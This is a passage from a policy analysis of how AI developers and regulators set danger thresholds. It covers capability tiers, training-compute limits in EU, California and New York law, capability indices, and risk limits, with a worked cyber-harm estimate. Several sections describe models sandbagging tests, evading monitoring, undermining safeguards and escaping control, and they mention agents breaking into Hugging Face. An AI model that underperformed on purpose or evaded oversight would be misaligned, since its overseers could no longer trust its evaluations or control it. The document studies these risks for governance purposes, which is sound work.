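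The three companies agree less about more capable actors. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for experts developing new weapons. A model could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold either by helping an expert or by doing the work itself through connected equipment. Anthropic's threshold requires only that a model replace one person with scarce skills on a human team, which it could do long before it could run the entire process alone.

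The different baselines also affect the result. The best models of 2023 could already answer many scientific questions, so an assessor who compares a new model with them will find less uplift than one who compares it with a world without generative AI. The same experiment could therefore lead to different verdicts under these policies, even if everyone agreed on how well the participants had done.

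### Cyber thresholds and added harm

The companies differ on what a hacking threshold should measure. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real attacks.

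A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two further conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Both conditions concern what the model can do, so evaluators can look for evidence in a controlled setting before release.

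A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how likely damage is and how large it would be. The company defines its thresholds in general as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm, but the cyber wording describes a result and does not list those capabilities, so an outside tester would have to work out what they are.

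The table of thresholds in Anthropic's main safety policy has no entry for cyber. The 2025 version said that advanced hacking could pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still assesses cyber offence under a separate framework, written to meet California's law on frontier AI.

A model can reach one kind of threshold without reaching the other. If tests establish that a model can attack ordinary company networks from start to finish without help, it has reached OpenAI's High threshold. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, an assessor also needs to estimate how many people would use the model for attacks, how often they would succeed, how much damage they would do, and how much of that damage would have happened anyway. The added harm might be small if defenders used similar models to repair their systems first.

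A threshold on added harm is closer to what people ultimately care about, and it avoids requiring burdensome safeguards for an ability that makes little difference. But it depends on facts about attackers and defenders that testing the model can't reveal. OpenAI's wording is more usable for a decision that a developer has to make before release. Estimates of harm can still help determine where to set a capability threshold, as Anterola and colleagues propose.

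OpenAI had to apply its framework's required response to Astra in August. Under the published framework, a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well as before release. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards adequate for that level, it must halt further development until it has. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

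According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its model Astra might be at the Critical level. It required its strictest security for work on Astra, allowed some training and testing that met this new standard to continue, and kept many other tasks paused. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released the model six days later, after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient.

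This is good evidence that a specific threshold can lead a company to act even when doing so sets it back, although the break-in at Hugging Face had already prompted part of the slowdown. OpenAI's preparation was also incomplete, because it had written the threshold more than a year earlier but was still working out the detailed response when it needed one.

### Precursors as early warnings

A precursor capability is an ability that tends to come before a more dangerous one, or that a model would need to do serious harm. Testers may be able to detect it in time to prepare. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems that show any precursor it lists, but under safety frameworks, precursors mostly lead to more testing or moderate safeguards.

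Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in April for significant risks that fall short of its main thresholds. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers two abilities that could help a model escape control: finding and using relevant facts about its own situation, and getting around basic oversight. When a model reaches this level, the company periodically assesses whether the model could undermine human control, including when the company's staff use it.

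Some precursors are important because they would weaken the tests or the safeguards themselves. OpenAI studies whether models can sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on a test, and whether they can undermine safeguards through deception or sabotage. A model that can sandbag could hide its hacking skills and score below a cyber threshold. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it must either test in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

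Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of completing a biological attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. In a simplified example with two stages, an attacker has a 50% chance of acquiring the necessary knowledge and then a 2% chance of succeeding at the practical work, so the overall chance is 1%. A model that makes the knowledge stage certain raises the overall chance only to 2%, while one that instead raises the chance at the practical stage to 20% brings it to 10%. Evidence that models are starting to help with the hardest stage would therefore be a more serious warning than another high score on a knowledge test.

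Precursors can also cause false alarms. Under Anthropic's early policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had originally considered did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing and faster preparation. That seems the right role for most precursors, since an extra round of tests does much less harm than an unnecessary ban and may reveal whether the feared capability is close.

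### Regulators ask for tiers, and companies write them

European and Californian rules have adopted capability thresholds without fixing the levels. Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the measure quoted by METR, signatories must define "appropriate" risk tiers for each systemic risk (broadly, a severe risk from the most capable models). These tiers must be defined in terms of model capabilities, and may also include a model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. They must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them.

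The requirement to define a tier that a company's models haven't reached is useful because it forces the company to think about the next danger before its models pose it. But each company decides how to define its tiers. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but lets them choose the thresholds.

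OpenAI wrote three tiers for cyber risks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in a document designed to meet both the European code and the Californian law. The third cyber tier repeats the two conditions for the Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI has concluded that Astra meets that threshold, so it has no published cyber tier higher than the one Astra has reached. To satisfy the code for Astra, OpenAI would apparently need to add a fourth cyber tier.

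The second biological tier also repeats the High threshold from OpenAI's safety framework, although the two documents define severe harm differently. The safety framework defines it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The regulatory document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI had derived each threshold from the amount of harm it was willing to accept, the regulatory document would probably have a stricter one. The identical wording suggests that OpenAI chose the capability description first and applied it to both.

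Companies can also change the response without changing the threshold. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. These rules are reasonable when a dangerous capability is already widely available, but they let one careless company lower the standard for the others. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure them, while leaving companies free to set stricter ones.

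### Common elements across twelve policies

The twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 have a good deal in common. The three dangers that they most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, for which recognising the threshold in time is a separate difficulty. METR also counted how many policies included each of nine elements:

| Element | Number of policies |
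|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

All twelve companies describe safeguards, but three (Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA) do not set capability thresholds for strengthening those safeguards. Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities are the least common element. This gap is worrying because a threshold gives little protection if the tests miss what a model can do. The six policies that contain all nine elements are those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

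The count records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. It also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which made the company's firmest commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. Agreement on the parts of a framework still gives regulators and outside reviewers a common set of questions. For example, they could ask every company for its baseline, even if they could not yet require them all to use the same one.

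### Where general ability returns

The argument for specific thresholds works best when someone can describe the dangerous act in advance. It works less well for loss of control, where the danger comes from a model doing many ordinary things competently without supervision. The July break-in at Hugging Face is an example. OpenAI states that Astra was not involved and was the first model it had placed at the Critical level. The agents that broke in were therefore running on a model that OpenAI had not placed above its highest cyber threshold.

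After the incident, OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It began to require extra monitoring for certain training and testing with tools whenever a model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That trigger depends on a model's overall capability rather than on a finding about one specific danger.

OpenAI's proposed tiers for loss of control come even closer to a definition of general intelligence. In the highest tier, which the company calls exploratory, a model is better than the most expert people at "most complex projects" and can work alone for long periods while evading monitoring. An assessor applying this tier would face the same problem of counting tasks as under the Sanders and Casar ban.

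## The case for proxies such as training compute and capability indices

A regulator can apply a capability threshold only after someone has tested the model, and good tests take time and specialists. A proxy threshold can be used earlier. The usual proxy is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers plan this amount in advance because they have to reserve the chips, so a regulator can learn that a large model is coming before anyone can test it for hacking or weapons skills.

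Training compute is also easy to check, and using it doesn't require a view on AGI. People who disagree about whether Astra is intelligent can still agree on how many chips OpenAI used to train it and for how long. Compute is a rough guide to capability because, among models built in similar ways at about the same time, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable.

### Counting the operations

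A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive body, gives a formula for estimating the total for many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token.

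Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is more than three times the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵, but about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would reach California's threshold with about 42 trillion tokens.

A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of the Commission's examples, a small language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At the same rate, 10,000 of these chips would pass 10²⁵ in a little over three weeks and 10²⁶ in nearly eight months. An inspector could use this method to check a developer's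 figure against the developer's chip records.

The compute count is not fully objective. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and be over the 10²⁵ threshold.

The laws also differ in which computation counts. The Commission includes computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer later discards, but leaves out safety tests and failed experiments. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic practice problems would have to report 1.1 × 10²⁶ to the Commission,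 but could argue in California that its total was below 10²⁶.

### What each line triggers

The EU sets two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally counts as "general-purpose", and its provider has basic documentation and transparency duties. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this higher threshold or of learning that it will. Open-source models above this threshold get no exemption.

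These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

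California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act use a single, higher training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties. Companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are outside both tiers of the New York law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

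| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³, plus language, image or video generation | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
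| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish transparency reports and report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | Broadly the same as California |

New York's law originally relied more on computation. It classed a developer as large if it had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, as JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* explains. A 2026 amendment replaced this threshold with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

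Revenue shows reasonably well which developers can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor way to identify those with dangerous models. An independent laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, sold nothing and trained a very powerful model would not count as a large developer in either state. New York's original test would have covered it if it had spent enough on computing.

The US government also had a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The government revoked the order in 2025, as Bello notes.

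A bill now in Congress would bring back the 10²⁶ threshold. According to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, the bill's "large" tier covers developers that took in over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more developing AI during the previous three years. The tier would include a heavily funded company with modest sales but would still exclude the laboratory with no sales.

### Where the number misleads

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate of these algorithmic improvements from benchmark results. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2029. New models with that same ability would fall below California's fixed line almost at once and below the EU's within three years.

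The number of models above the EU's line is growing anyway, because developers are also spending more. The line was meant to single out the most advanced models. In 2024 these came from a handful of companies and cost tens of millions of euros to train, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the line to ease the burden on local firms, and that Bengio also supported a revision.

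As of April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the European Union's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July, left the threshold unchanged.

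A regulator who wants to follow the most advanced models should raise the compute threshold as training budgets grow, while one who wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act favours the first aim, since the Commission does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A provider could therefore release a model in 2029 with all the abilities of a 2026 frontier model and argue that its capabilities were no longer high-impact.

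Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens of training text with the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 8 × 10²³ operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on this text and nine trillion other tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU's threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the larger one's capability. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, but the amended definition in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* has only the 10²⁶ test.

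After a model's release, other companies can also change it with little compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who wanted to remove its safeguards, or train it further on virology papers, would need far less.

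Training totals also leave out the computation people spend when they use a model. The same model uses about a thousand times as much computation to write a million tokens of reasoning as to write a thousand, and may solve much harder problems, but its training total doesn't change. Training totals also don't measure how many copies of a model a customer will run. A thousand agents took part in July's break-in at Hugging Face.

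Specialised models are a different problem, because a model that designs proteins or viruses could be dangerous without being large or general. The Commission's guidelines exclude narrow systems even when they are large, so these duties do not apply to, for example, a weather model trained with 10²⁴ operations. New York's law likewise applies only to models designed for "generality of output". Biden's lower compute threshold for biological data was an attempt to deal with this problem, and none of the three laws has an equivalent.

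### Compute as a first filter

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that officials can correct its mistakes. EU law allows corrections in both directions. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using evidence such as benchmark results, but it has to prove this and must carry out its duties in the meantime. It can't rely on its safeguards to make the case, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

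This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, since a mistake leads only to some paperwork and testing. It is less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model only if somebody notices it, and the threshold was meant to tell officials where to look. California's definition has no comparable way to add a smaller model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53.

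How much this matters depends on whether a regulator is watching for the first model with a new dangerous ability or for the cheaper models that follow. The first such model is likely to come from one of the largest training runs, so a compute threshold should catch it. Distilled and more efficient versions may come later from companies whose training runs never come near the threshold, but by then regulators should know which ability to test for.

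### How a capability index works

A capability index is a single score of general ability that combines many benchmarks. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The ECI draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A simple average would not work, because developers test their models on different benchmarks, some much harder than others.

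The index borrows a method from educational testing, which lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the score that the model should get. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

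A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As its ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%. The slope is a property of the benchmark and determines how steep the curve is. Epoch compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
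|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A computer program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain all the published scores. It can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test, through models released in between that took some of each one's tests. It uses no information about training compute or release dates. Each model gets an estimate and a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the method's assumptions. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's ability.

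The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Near the middle of the curve, one point adds about two percentage points to the expected score on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch, when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

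*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* likens the index to IQ and objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. A rise from 130 to 140 is as large as a rise from 140 to 150 only if the S-shaped curve the index assumes is the right one. This is a serious problem for measuring whether progress is speeding up, which Anthropic has tried to do with an index of this kind. It matters much less when the index is used as a trigger, because the index then only has to rank models correctly around one point.

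The ranking itself is less reliable when models have different strengths. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that benchmark scores reflect more than one kind of ability and tries a version of the index with four kinds. Two models could both score 150 on Epoch's scale even if one was much better at hacking. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that are not in the general one, so a trigger based on it would be close to a capability threshold.

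### An index or compute as the trigger

An index measures what a model can do, so it avoids some of the main problems with compute. If a distilled model does as well as the large one it learned from, it gets about the same score, however little compute its training used. The score also reflects gains from more efficient training methods, and it can reflect gains from extra computation during the test. But an index can't give a warning before training, because there is no model to test. Like compute, it can also miss specialised abilities. Epoch acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

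Using an index as a legal trigger would also change how developers behave. Developers now want high scores, and Epoch warns that some tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are. If a score of 150 triggered new legal duties, a company just above it would have a reason to publish fewer results or to test its model with weak tools. A regulator would therefore have to choose the benchmarks and run them itself, which would cost more than checking chip records. The tests would still be cheaper and less sensitive than a study of biological weapons.

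Scores can also change when the model hasn't. Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly without being retested. A company's model could cross a legal threshold because of competitors' results. Lawmakers could prevent this by freezing one version of the index for a year, but they would also have to decide how to handle uncertainty. A model with an estimated score of 148 and a range of 145 to 151 is probably but not certainly below a threshold of 150.

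The EU could adopt an index without rewriting the AI Act, because Article 51 already refers to "indicators and benchmarks" and the Commission can add new ones through secondary legislation. Compute could remain the early trigger, so that officials know when a large model is coming, and they could use the index to identify smaller models once they exist.

OpenAI's monitoring rule after the Hugging Face break-in suggests how to set the threshold. OpenAI compared models with a known one, GPT-5.6 Sol, without defining general intelligence. A regulator could similarly choose a reference model and require dangerous-capability tests for any model if the top of its range on the index reached the reference model's score. Using the top of the range would produce some false alarms, but each would lead only to a round of tests.

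## The case for starting from a limit on harm

A regulator who uses training compute or a capability index has to pick a number, such as 10²⁵ operations or a score of 150, that isn't based on a decision about how much danger people will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that society should make that decision first. It would set a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and size of harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit.

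For example, a risk threshold might prohibit releasing an AI model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in a million. Analysts would then build a risk model by tracing how the AI model's abilities could lead to such an attack and estimating how likely each step is. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

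In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. That can make a threshold stricter than the danger warrants.

A limit on harm also lets a developer compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without one, a company might tolerate ten times as much risk from hacking as from biological weapons and not notice. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to rationalise a high risk later. A company that has just spent a billion dollars on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable, whatever that risk turns out to be.

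But that incentive remains, because a company that can't change the limit can still produce a low estimate, and the estimates are uncertain enough to make this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that no assessor can manipulate the overall estimate.

They also concede that risk is much harder to estimate than capability. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers. They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. In practice, this differs little from what companies with capability thresholds already do, except that the companies would have to explain how much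 harm each threshold allows.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate from component tests and the records of whole fleets.

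The British nuclear industry uses two limits on the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Two limits would suit AI better than one, because a developer whose risk estimate fell between them could notify a regulator or run more tests instead of abandoning the model.

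The numbers are harder to borrow. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Before copying one of these limits, a lawmaker would have to decide which industry AI resembles.

The scope of a limit matters as much as its size. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced the three separate limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI company that applied a limit separately to each of ten kinds of attack could accept ten times the total risk of a company that applied the same limit to all ten together.

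Regulators would also have to define added risk. If a developer is allowed to assume that its competitors are about to release equally dangerous models, it can argue that its own release adds very little risk. Every developer could make the same argument, and all of them could behave recklessly because they expected the others to.

The largest difference is in the data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on how to express the risks of frontier AI, and notes that loss of control has no relevant history. Cyberattacks have a long history, but it doesn't include catastrophes. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, considers a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused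 by any cyberattack on a grid so far.

### What the law calls catastrophic

*California SB 53* (2025) writes an amount of harm into law. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An earlier draft analysed by a California State Assembly committee required more than 100 casualties.

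Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the definition excludes harm from already public information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, 50 people or $1 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues.

This sets the size of the harm but not its likelihood, and a risk threshold needs both. A one-in-100 yearly chance of killing 60 people is probably "material", but the wording leaves unclear whether a one-in-100,000 chance is. Anterola and colleagues point out that because developers choose their own thresholds, California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework but not for missing a shared standard.

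### Multiplying attempts, success and harm

To compare a model with a limit, analysts need an estimate of the harm it would cause. The usual starting point is a simple product:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In one example, ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage. That makes 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year. The paper checks this estimate by working out what each gang member would earn and comparing that with court cases and wages. This check is possible because ransomware leaves a trail of payments.

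*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, applies the same product to ten kinds of cybercrime. For each kind, the added harm is the expected harm with AI minus the baseline, which is the expected harm without it:

added harm = (attempts × success × harm, with AI) − (attempts × success × harm, without AI)

The sum over all ten is the added harm if anyone can use the model over the internet. A multiplier then adjusts the sum for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access, lower if the developer vets its customers, and higher if the developer publishes the weights.

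### The cyber example

The worked example is about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. It completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

Ransomware against large companies illustrates the calculation. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and do $4 million of damage each, for a baseline of $100 billion. They assume the model leads to 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, as in the simulation. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The table gives the figures for this crime and three of the other nine kinds.

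| Crime | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
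| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

All ten together come to $67.9 billion a year. The form of release then changes the answer enormously:

| Form of release | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
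| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Vetting gets a range because it should keep out most petty criminals, while a state's hackers can pose as a legitimate business.

Only two of these inputs, the $500 billion annual total for all cybercrime and the six completions out of ten, come from outside evidence. The rest are assumptions by Anterola and colleagues, who call them illustrative and warn against using them for release decisions. They chose the amounts for the ten crimes so that they would add up to $500 billion. Nobody has measured the 20% rise in phishing attempts or any of the release multipliers.

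The assumptions largely determine the result. Under public access, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, and one that completed it twice in ten attempts, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, would add $55.9 billion. Most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, for which the simulation provides no evidence. If the limit were $1 billion, even the model that always failed would exceed it by a factor of about 50. The calculation therefore can't show what score on this test should be the capability threshold, even though finding that threshold was the reason for starting from a limit on harm.

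Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole attack in the test at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. They justify this threshold by the change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. This capability threshold is sensible and doesn't depend on the harm model.

Several other choices could move the total a long way:

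- **Success rate.** Success in a simulation may not carry over to real companies. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply estimates for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they used. At that rate, ransomware against large companies would add $1.7 billion instead of $12 billion.
- **Existing criminals.** The calculation counts only the extra attempts. If the 50,000 existing attempts also began to succeed 60% of the time, total harm from this crime would rise from $100 billion to $132 billion, and the added harm would be $32 billion.
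- **Defence.** The model assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If it cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The estimate's treatment of release is more useful than its total. To bring the estimated harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. An auditor could compare that target with how often false identities pass the developer's checks and how often users get around its filters. The 1.5% is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, but it gives a vague promise of "trusted access" a specific target that a company could be asked to prove it meets.

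The forum post *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* raises a more basic objection. If cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars a year, anything that makes attackers 1% more productive does more than $10 billion of harm, and by that logic governments should ban useful improvements to ordinary software. The objection holds against any limit that counts every small contribution to crime and ignores the benefits. Koessler and colleagues would narrow the scope. They think the case for limits is strongest where a single event could do great damage and no other company between the developer and the user could be held accountable. California's definition also covers single events, so it fits the cyber estimate poorly.

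### A year of crime and a single incident

The $500 billion baseline comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviewed 27 earlier estimates ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. The baseline combines about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and repair costs to businesses, and $100 billion in other spending on defence. The paper scales up the first two figures from American and British surveys, and gives a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the total.

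The added harm scales with the baseline, so public access to Mythos Preview would add $13.6 billion at the bottom of this interval and $135.8 billion at the top, both far above $1 billion. Access for vetted customers would add $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion. The top estimate for vetted customers would pass $1 billion if the assumed multipliers were too low by a factor of two, which is quite possible because nobody has measured them.

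No one could confirm the estimate afterwards either, because a $1 billion increase is 0.2% of $500 billion and the interval is $900 billion wide. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal gradual increases caused by AI, and suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or changes in how many people fraud operations employ.

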